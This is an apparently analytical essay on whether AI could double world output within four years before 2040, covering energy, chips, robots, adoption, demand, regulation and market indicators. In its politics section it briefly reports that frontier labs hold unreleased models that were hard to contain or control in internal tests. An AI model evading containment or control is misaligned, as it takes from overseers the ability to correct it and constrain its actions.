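*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is stronger evidence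 than a staff survey because it measures the pace of progress itself. But a doubling of speed could still be a one-off gain, and the finding concerns AI capabilities at one company.

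## What could hold growth below the required rate?

Even if AI could do most human work, output might not double in four years. The world would have to build power stations, chip plants and robots faster than it ever has, and firms would have to reorganise around them. Someone would also have to buy the extra output, and governments or AI companies might restrict the technology. These limits are severe over four years. Shortages of land, minerals and sunlight matter much less, because they would probably not stop growth until output had multiplied several times.

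### Electricity and chips

The world economy could double with less than twice as much energy if it used energy more efficiently. If energy use per unit of output fell by 2% a year, doubling output in four years would take 84% more energy, so supply would have to grow 16.5% a year. If it fell by 5% a year, supply would have to grow 13% a year. China's electricity generation almost doubled in the five years to 2007, growing about 15% a year, but the whole world's energy supply would have to grow at roughly that pace. The United States has little recent experience of such growth. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, the rush to build data centres and factories has only just ended two decades of flat growth in the US electricity sector.

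Some kinds of growth use less energy than others. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Korinek expects much of the growth from very advanced AI to come from better quality and new goods rather than larger quantities. A more accurate medical diagnosis, for example, need not use more energy than a less accurate one. Growth of this kind would make energy less of a limit than the arithmetic implies, though robots, factories and data centres would still need a great deal of power.

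Chip plants are slower to build than most factories. A leading plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer who develops AI for a US plant, puts growth in worldwide capacity at about 7% a year for all chips and 14% for the most advanced ones. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise these rates only to about 9% and 17–18%. Concrete would still have to cure, test wafers can take months to process, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest features. The engineer calls the figures "ultimately a guess".

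Even growing at 17–18% a year, advanced chip capacity would almost double in four years, and each chip would probably do more. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu cite an estimate that the cost of computing halves about every 2.5 years. If computing power per chip improved at the same pace, total computing power would grow nearly sixfold in four years, before counting any improvement in software. The physicist Damon Binder, answering readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), says that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long construction times by building more plants at once. This would not help much if ASML could not supply the machines for those plants.

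### Robots and factories

Robots start from a much smaller base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the trend may not last. Manufacturers make about 570,000 industrial robot arms a year, but production of this mature product takes eight years to double.

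Wars show how quickly factories can respond to urgent demand. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in synthetic rubber output rose from almost nothing to 4.65-fold a year, though the industry still took four years to build. If a similar surge in demand for robots began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Present factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

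These numbers are small beside the 6.9 billion machine workers that would double world output if the existing capital stock stayed the same. If half of that work is physical, and each robot works around the clock and does the work of four people, the world would need about 860 million robots. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept doubling every year, the world would have that many in late 2036. If production doubled every 16 months, the slow end of Denain and Rivière's wartime range for mature products, the world would reach that number in 2038.

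So robot production doesn't rule out a doubling before 2040, but it leaves little room for delay. The surge in demand would have to start in about a year and continue for a decade. Machines designed for one job would help. For example, a driverless lorry is a better replacement for a driver than a humanoid robot driving an ordinary lorry.

### Could the machines build more machines?

Robots could eventually help build robot factories, a possibility Denain and Rivière mostly leave out. Binder estimates how fast an economy run by AI and robots could reproduce itself, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The calculation assumes AI and robots replace all workers but production methods otherwise stay the same. If the economy reinvested all its output, it would double in roughly 10 to 15 months, depending on how many hours a day the machines ran. With moderate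 saving, it would double in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also conclude that once AI does all cognitive work, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The returns would attract investors. If a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour almost without stopping, as Binder assumes, it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

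Today's economy could not grow this fast from the start, because it makes too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models a shift toward machinery and metal in the United States that keeps consumption at or above its present level. Binder uses energy supply as the best single measure of the economy's size, and energy is also the slowest to grow of the most important industries. The table gives the time after full automation, with machines running around the clock.

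| Share of output invested | Construction delay | First doubling of energy supply | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Up to 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Up to 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Up to 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

In the middle two rows, the first doubling takes slightly more than four years and the second takes less. A four-year window that opened a year or two after full automation would therefore probably contain a doubling. This is the best evidence that construction alone would not prevent a four-year doubling. The calculation is optimistic, though, because a planner in the model always directs investment to the right industries, and the calculation starts only once machines can do every job. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* finds that better choices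 of equipment and methods could cut the minimum doubling time to four to eight months, but those gains would matter most after the difficult first few years.

Davidson and Hadshar think AI directing human workers could raise output of physical goods about tenfold before robots take over the work. Their estimate assumes that workers become twice as productive, better management triples output, and twice as many people do manual work. If even a quarter of that increase were possible within four years, output of goods would more than double. But a threefold gain from better management is a very large claim, and millions of office workers would have to retrain for manual jobs almost immediately.

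### How quickly would firms adopt AI?

Slow adoption could hold growth down, because firms can take decades to use a new technology well. Around 1900, roughly two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in US factories. They did not supply half until about 1920, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. Faster adoption does not guarantee rapid growth. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) estimates that broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in output per person in the leading economy never exceeded 3% a year, even with steam, electricity and computers.

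The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that most companies are still experimenting with AI or running pilots, while about a third have begun to use it on a larger scale. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4% of all US work in mid-2026. That share would have to double every nine or ten months to reach the 30% in their extreme scenario by the start of 2030. Even then, output would grow slightly too slowly to double in four years.

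AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did. It has reached 1.4% of all US work less than four years after ChatGPT's release, and most office workers already have the computers they need to use it. New firms could also organise themselves around AI and take business from slower competitors, though this would be harder in hospitals, construction and government.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that steady adoption can produce a late burst of growth, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. To illustrate this with the formula for freeing tasks, suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, machines take over another 5% of today's tasks each year at no cost, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If the supply of ordinary capital keeps up, output doubles in the four years when the automated share rises from 32% to 52%. If machines take over only 1% a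 year, a four-year doubling can't begin until they do 86% of tasks. Slow adoption might only delay the doubling, but a ten-year delay would still push it past 2040.

AI adoption also has to be widespread. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Rafael Proenca expects poor countries to gain relatively little from the first wave of AI, which will do cognitive work. This would hold down world output most when measured at PPP.

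### Who would buy the extra output?

Producing more of something adds less and less to growth if people don't want much more of it. Understanding AI gives the example of clothing. In the nineteenth century, most people had only one or two changes of clothes, so the textile industry grew quickly as prices fell. By the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans had full closets, and they spent the savings on health care, education and recreation instead. If AI makes many goods cheap, people may spend more on homes in popular places or care from other people. Total output would then depend increasingly on things whose supply AI cannot easily increase. The Bennett School of Public Policy argues that most studies overlook this, because they estimate how much more AI could help people produce but rarely examine how the extra output would be used.

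Erdil and Besiroglu test an unfavourable case in which people insist that humans do a quarter of the work behind what they buy and will hardly accept substitutes (an elasticity of one third). If machines supplied everything else without limit, output would double even if nobody changed jobs, and would rise eightfold if displaced workers moved into the work reserved for humans. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of 5–10% more realistic. A preference for human work is therefore a weak objection to a single doubling, although machines would have to supply vast amounts of everything else within four years. The eightfold figure assumes that people keep working, but the economist Basil Halperin told Understanding AI that they might work much less once everything was cheap.

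People also need enough income to buy more. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls so far that their total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Nearly all the gain in GDP goes to owners of capital, who spend less of each extra dollar than workers do.

If consumption grew more slowly than output, investment would have to grow faster. If investment starts at 25% of output and consumption does not grow, investment must rise fivefold, to 62.5% of output, for output to double in four years. If consumption grew 10% a year, investment would still need to rise 3.6-fold, to 45% of output.

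But firms mostly invest because they expect to sell something. In a Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation could shrink the consumer market and leave AI developers with too little return on innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation compares an economy in which owners spend all their income on more capital to China's ghost cities, where new homes stood empty.

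Governments could prevent much of this shortfall by taxing the owners of capital and giving the money to everyone else, or by buying more goods and services themselves. Binder notes that an arms race could push investment very high, since military spending doesn't depend on consumer demand. The Foundation for American Innovation regards weak demand as a temporary problem that central banks and governments can correct. But even a temporary slump, if it lasted two years, would take up half of a four-year window.

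### Politics, safety and conflict

Opposition to data centres is already a political force in the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Developers can build elsewhere, so these votes alone will not stop AI. But opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, and people could object on the same grounds to the many power stations and factories needed for a doubling.

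Governments and AI companies can also keep models off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned in less than three weeks. The companies themselves could cause a longer delay. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. An unreleased model can speed up research inside a laboratory, but it cannot be used to run factories or hospitals.

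Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold AI back for long. They expect it to slow AI without stopping it, as arms control has done with the spread of nuclear weapons, because AI offers such large economic and military advantages. Better software also keeps reducing the computing power AI needs, which makes rules harder to enforce. They cite England, which tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the industrial revolution. People smuggled both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder similarly argues that competition makes restraint unstable, and that a fully automated economy could double about once a year even under heavy regulation.

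These arguments are stronger evidence that restrictions eventually fail than that they fail quickly. England kept its bans for decades. Restrictions could also prevent a four-year doubling without covering the whole world. If countries producing half of world output restricted AI and grew 3% a year, the other half would have to grow 30% a year for world output to double in four years.

AI could also help people attack the economy. Charles Jones names attacks on the electric grid and the financial system as scenarios to worry about (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If an attack or a war reduced world output by 2.7% in one year, as much as it fell in 2020, output would have to grow 27% in each of the other three years to double within four years. A war might also cut off the supply of ASML's machines or the chips made with them. But not every conflict reduces measured output, as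 the American boom during the Second World War showed.

### How much weight do the objections deserve?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth this century, assuming that AI can do most or all human work. They use verbal ratings, each with a probability range.

| Objection | Rating | Probability that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
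| Regulation slows AI | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs cannot grow fast enough | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to align with people's intentions | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from humans | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
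| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit production | Very unlikely | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would imply about a 24% chance that none of them prevented explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth higher, at about even, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, AI that was exceptionally good at solving problems could probably find ways around several obstacles at once. Their Epoch AI summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, names regulation, slow automation and alignment as the strongest objections.

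For the second objection in the table, Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. After farming began, growth rose about thirtyfold before slower population growth held it back. If one new obstacle appears for every thirtyfold rise, there is a 40% chance of meeting another before growth rises tenfold. A four-year doubling needs only about a sixfold rise, which lowers the chance to about a third. One historical case is a weak basis for a probability, and they settle on a lower one after looking at land, energy and capital separately.

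The table's ratings do not apply unchanged to a doubling before 2040. Growth of 18.9% a year is easier to reach than 30%, but the deadline is sixty years earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu think slow automation could delay the effects of AI by 30–40 years at most, which would still leave time for explosive growth this century. But even half that delay would rule out a doubling before 2040, so slow automation and regulation deserve much more weight here than in the table.

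### Do all five of Moll and Imas's assumptions have to hold?

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are optimistic about AI's abilities but much more doubtful about growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which would raise output by 17–22% in four years. They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

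1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

A four-year doubling requires part of the first assumption. Automation must be fast, but under favourable conditions it need only reach between a third and just over half of tasks. It must also spread well beyond the advanced economies that Moll and Imas discuss, or those economies must grow far faster than the world average.

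The second assumption can also be weaker. Spending on automated goods can fall as a share of the total, so long as people buy enough of them before losing interest. Even in the case where people reserve a quarter of the work for humans, GDP could double once if everything else were in unlimited supply.

The third assumption has to hold almost completely, because unsold goods add to GDP only briefly, while inventories are growing. But the buyers could be firms or governments instead of households. The fourth assumption is stronger than necessary. Growth could survive many attacks if the damage stayed small compared with the gains, though a single disaster at the wrong time could prevent the doubling.

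The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, since Binder's automated economy grows rapidly with existing production methods, but it may have to hold for cheap, capable robots to arrive in time. Moll and Imas therefore set stricter conditions than a single doubling requires. Fast automation and enough spending would still be hard to achieve, especially across the whole world at once.

They also advise people to think about how rich the world would be, because high growth rates soon produce enormous wealth. Growth of 16.6% a year would multiply output tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Like Benjamin Jones's argument about a thousandfold rise in incomes, this is a weak argument against a single doubling late in the period. If output grew 3% a year until 2035 and then doubled by 2039, the world would produce 2.6 times as much as in 2026. Growth over the whole period would average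 7.7% a year, below the double-digit rates that Moll and Imas consider very unlikely.

### Which limits would bind first?

Natural resources would mostly become a problem after the first doubling. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, and the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Binder expects poorer ores to make mining more expensive over several doublings, but to reduce the maximum growth rate by only about two percentage points. Oil would run short sooner. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and switching to other energy sources would slow growth, but a single doubling would need much less oil.

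The laws of physics are even less of a constraint over four years. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* points out that an energy system cannot reproduce itself faster than it generates the energy needed to build a copy. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day would generate that much energy in ten days. People's wants probably have limits too, but most of the world still lacks much of what rich people buy today.

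Over four years, delays would be the main limit on growth. A chip plant that takes three years to build can contribute for only one year if construction starts at the beginning of the period, and a firm that spends two years reorganising has used up half the time. Companies could avoid some of these delays by building plants, power lines and robot factories in advance, but they would have to spend trillions of dollars before they knew whether the demand would be there. Slow permits, safety restrictions or a slump in spending could take up the remaining time, even if none of them would hold growth down permanently.

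## When would the acceleration have to begin, and is it visible yet?

World output could still double between 2035 and 2039 if growth stayed at its usual 3% until 2032 and the growth rate then doubled every two years. If the growth rate doubled only every four years, the acceleration would have to be starting now, and the world growth figures for 2026 show no sign of one. AI investment and AI companies' revenue are growing extremely fast, but both are still small compared with the world economy.

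### Working back from 2039

Only the growth rates of 2036 to 2039 count towards the last window that meets the deadline. Suppose growth is 3% in a starting year S, and the growth rate then doubles every d years. Growth in year t is

3% × 2^((t − S)/d).

If the acceleration starts in 2032 (S = 2032) and the growth rate doubles every two years (d = 2), growth is 12%, 17%, 24% and 34% in the four years from 2036. Output rises 118%, more than the 100% needed to double. If the acceleration starts in 2033 instead, the rates are 8.5%, 12%, 17% and 24%, and output rises only 76%. The table gives the latest starting year for other values of d.

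| Growth rate doubles every | Last possible year of 3% growth | Growth in 2036, 2037, 2038 and 2039 | Rise in output, 2035–2039 | Rise if the start is a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2035 | 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% | 118% | 52% |
| 18 months | 2033 | 12%, 19%, 30%, 48% | 157% | 87% |
| 2 years | 2032 | 12%, 17%, 24%, 34% | 118% | 76% |
| 3 years | 2029 | 15%, 19%, 24%, 30% | 121% | 90% |
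| 4 years | 2026 | 17%, 20%, 24%, 29% | 124% | 99% |
| 5 years | 2024 | 16%, 18%, 21%, 24% | 105% | 88% |

Past accelerations were much slower than any of these. The fastest lasting doubling of the world's growth rate, from 2.3% a year in 1924–1954 to 4.8% in 1954–1969, took roughly two decades. If the next acceleration is as gradual, it is already too late for a four-year doubling of world GDP before 2040.

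Models of AI automation allow growth to accelerate much faster. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, US growth rises from a little over 2% to 15.4 log points in about three and a half years, so the growth rate doubles roughly every 15 months. This is only an illustration for one country, but if world growth rose as quickly, the acceleration could begin well into the 2030s and still double world GDP before 2040.

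World output would give little warning. On the two-year path, growth is 4.2% in 2033 and 6% in 2034, which could be mistaken for ordinary good years. Growth doesn't exceed the 1964 record of 7.2% until 2035, and statisticians would publish the 2035 figure in 2036, after the four-year window had already begun. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a doubling by 2039, although it does count against the slower paths.

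### From capable AI to faster growth

AI has to become able to do most work, then firms have to deploy it, and then output has to respond. On the two-year path, growth passes the required average of 18.9% in about 2037. If deployment and response together took five years, AI would have to be able to do most work by about 2032, or by 2027 if they took ten. If they took about forty years, as with electric motors in US factories, AI would have needed that ability in the 1990s.

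Most older forecasts of capable AI are too late for this timetable. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, collected several of them:

- In a survey published in 2018, the median AI researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. A 2022 survey moved this only two or three years earlier.
- Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.
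- Davidson's median in 2023 was 2043.
- In another survey, the median economist expected human-level machine intelligence after 2070, while the median AI researcher expected it before 2050.

These forecasts are all at least three years old, so they are a poor guide to what people who have used today's models would expect. Cotra's median moved ten years closer in two years. The surveys also use a stricter condition than a four-year doubling requires, since on the earlier estimates, automating between a third and just over half of tasks could be enough in favourable circumstances.

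Metaculus forecasters have estimated how long after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, world output will first be 25% above its previous peak. This delay combines deployment and response. The median forecast for *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) was 4.2 years in March 2025. By October 2025 it had fallen to 3.4 years, according to the figures shown with another Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). The middle half of the October forecast ran from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it.

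On the latest two-year path, growth first exceeds 25% in 2039. With the median gap between AGI and growth that fast, AGI would have to arrive by about 2036. With a gap of 13.7 years, it would have to exist already. At the lower end of the range, the growth comes before AGI. This could happen if AI that falls short of AGI automates enough work.

The median gap is probably too short. Only 65 people answered the question. A larger group of 174 gave a 58% chance that growth would reach 30% within 15 years of human-level AI. The smaller group's answers imply about a 75% chance of 25% growth within 14 years. The larger group's higher threshold may explain some of the difference, but that group seems less confident that very fast growth will follow at all.

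Binder's model of an economy run by AI and robots implies an earlier deadline, because in it a four-year doubling can begin only after a year or two of full automation. The last four-year window opens in 2035, so machines would have to be able to do every job by about 2033 or 2034. Partial automation would have to start raising growth before then to produce the gradual path in the table.

### What would count as evidence?

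Several other statistics should move before world output does, because companies have to buy chips and build factories before they can produce much more. The table gives the current value of each and a rough threshold that an ordinary boom would be unlikely to reach.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Evidence of an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| World growth | 3.2% in 2026 (forecast) | Above 6% for two years, with no slump beforehand |
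| US output per hour worked | Up 2.4% in a year | Above 4.4% a year for two years |
| World investment | About 27% of output | 35% of output and still rising |
| Revenue of leading AI developers | About 0.1% of world output | 1% of world output |
| Workers' share of US business output | 52.7% | Falling by more than 1 point a year for three years |
| US ten-year real interest rate | 2.9% | Above 5% without central banks raising rates |

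Any one of these could pass its threshold for reasons unrelated to AI, but such reasons would be a much less plausible explanation if several passed within a few years.

### World growth and productivity

In October the IMF put world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). In December the OECD forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). A growth rate on course to double every four years would be about 3.6% in 2027 and 4.2% in 2028, above the OECD's forecasts for both years.

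AI is already affecting world growth, mainly through spending to build it. IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting the damage from a 41% rise in oil prices. The benefits are concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the April report.

The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Adding 0.6 points to growth of 3.3% gives 3.9%, a rate that would double output in 18 years. Fewer than 10% of people use AI intensively at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise around it. The estimate starts from current levels of adoption, so it is weak evidence of what more capable AI could do in the 2030s.

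US productivity gives a somewhat stronger signal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the Bureau's first estimate for the same quarter, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%.

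Since the end of 2019, US productivity has grown 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The threshold of 4.4% is twice that average. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the past year, which would pass the threshold if the whole business sector matched that growth and sustained it for another year. In manufacturing, where cheap robots should have a large effect, productivity fell 0.1%.

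### Investment and revenue

The AI boom is much easier to see in investment. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that US businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. The increase adds at most 1.2% to the level of US GDP, and less in practice, because much of the equipment is imported and adds to another country's output.

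Capital spending at five large American technology companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, exceeded $400 billion in 2025, more than four times its 2020 level. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to surpass the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. He projects that spending on the US AI build-out will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railway or electrification booms.

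That would still be too little to double world output. The projected build-out costs $10.3 trillion over eight years, whereas raising world investment from 27% of output to 35% would take about $10 trillion extra every year. Even that increase is only two-thirds of the annual spending in the earlier example of adding 6.9 billion machine workers.

The growth rate of AI investment is more impressive than its level. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up about 60%. If that spending kept growing by 60% a year, it would reach almost $10 trillion in 2031, early enough for the two-year path. But companies that already spend more than their cash flow would have to borrow enormous sums or earn much more from AI.

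Their customers' revenue is growing fast enough to make this conceivable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. The rate had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. These are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, and reports of them can be wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's rate at $50 billion in October. That is consistent with the just over $40 billion that You and Bye used for August, so the correction does not undermine their total.

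If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach 1% of world output around the end of 2028 and 10% about two years later. Few companies of any size have sustained growth like that, so whether revenue reaches 1% on that schedule is a useful test. Revenue overstates the effect on output, though. A firm that pays for an AI system instead of an accountant may produce no more than before, and GDP does not separately count AI sales that are inputs to other products.

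### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a more systematic way to look for an approaching acceleration. His model has two inputs, ordinary labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, the slow-growing input limits overall growth.

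Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which is close to the rate needed to double GDP in four years. He then listed what should appear in US data beforehand.

| Test | Result, with data up to about 2014 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century from the required level |
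| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Productivity is speeding up outside information technology | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. Some of his results would be different today, because productivity growth has recovered from its 2010s slump and spending on computers has roughly doubled relative to GDP. But weak manufacturing productivity suggests that the last test still fails.

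The third test, a rising capital share, is the easiest to update. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The remaining 47.3% is capital's share by Nordhaus's definition. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. At the trend he measured, a little under half a percentage point a year, reaching 80% would take another 70 years. To reach it by 2038, the share would have to rise by 2.7 points a year.

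A smaller change would already be informative. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of income falls by about 1 percentage point a year in the substantial case and about 4 points a year in the extreme one. Because their measure covers the whole economy, its changes are easier to compare with the official series than its levels. A fall of 1 point a year for three years would point to at least the substantial case, unless a surge in energy profits or a weaker job market explained it.

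Even people who take AI seriously had mixed reactions to the tests. In *Are we approaching the singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant accepts that the tests are evidence against an imminent singularity but doubts parts of the model, including the slow growth of physical capital. Based only on this kind of economic evidence, the participant would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still give an early one a meaningful probability.

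The tests are better at ruling out a gradual acceleration than a sudden one. In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year and growth takes about 70 years to explode. AI software has recently improved far faster than 10% a year. If AI learned to do a large share of jobs within a few years, capital's share could depart from its trend just as quickly, and an extrapolation from data up to 2014 would not have predicted it.

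### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Financial markets might give an earlier warning, because investors try to anticipate growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Interest rates must then rise until enough people are willing to lend. Chow and colleagues start from a standard equation for this, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

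Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience and g is the growth of consumption per person. σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and is unrelated to the substitution between tasks discussed earlier. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. During a four-year doubling, the real rate would be about 19%.

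Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They also find that real rates rise when professional forecasters expect faster growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and argued that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

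Real interest rates have since risen, which makes them much less reassuring for sceptics. The US ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

The rise in yields has more ordinary explanations, however. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models that attribute much of the year's rise to expected short-term rates. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) reports that in late November investors expected the American and European central banks to raise rates in December, and that higher oil prices were also pushing up European yields. Heavy borrowing to build data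 centres could also raise real rates, whether or not the data centres pay off.

Even a serious chance of a doubling might be hard to see in a ten-year yield. If investors were certain that growth would follow the two-year path and that consumption would grow as fast as output, the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 would imply a ten-year real yield about 1.8 percentage points higher than under steady 3% growth. The increase is this small because most of the acceleration comes near or after the end of the ten years. If investors gave the path only a 20% chance, the yield would be about 0.3 points higher, an effect that a single central bank decision could hide. The table's 5% threshold is roughly today's yield plus the 1.8-point increase.

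Real rates could also rise because investors thought AI might kill everyone, which would leave them little reason to save. Chow and colleagues regard this as a strength of the measure for forecasting powerful AI, but it makes real rates less useful for forecasting output.

Several economists doubt that interest rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If growth keeps bringing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could remain just as valuable to them when they are rich, and they would have no reason to save less. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's.

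Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, gives a more direct counterexample, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. One plausible reason is that people who fear losing their wages to AI want safe savings, even if the economy is booming.

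Market reactions to AI news also fit poorly with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI progress. Under the Ramsey rule, these falls would mean investors had become more pessimistic about growth, but Kung and Paron question that interpretation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

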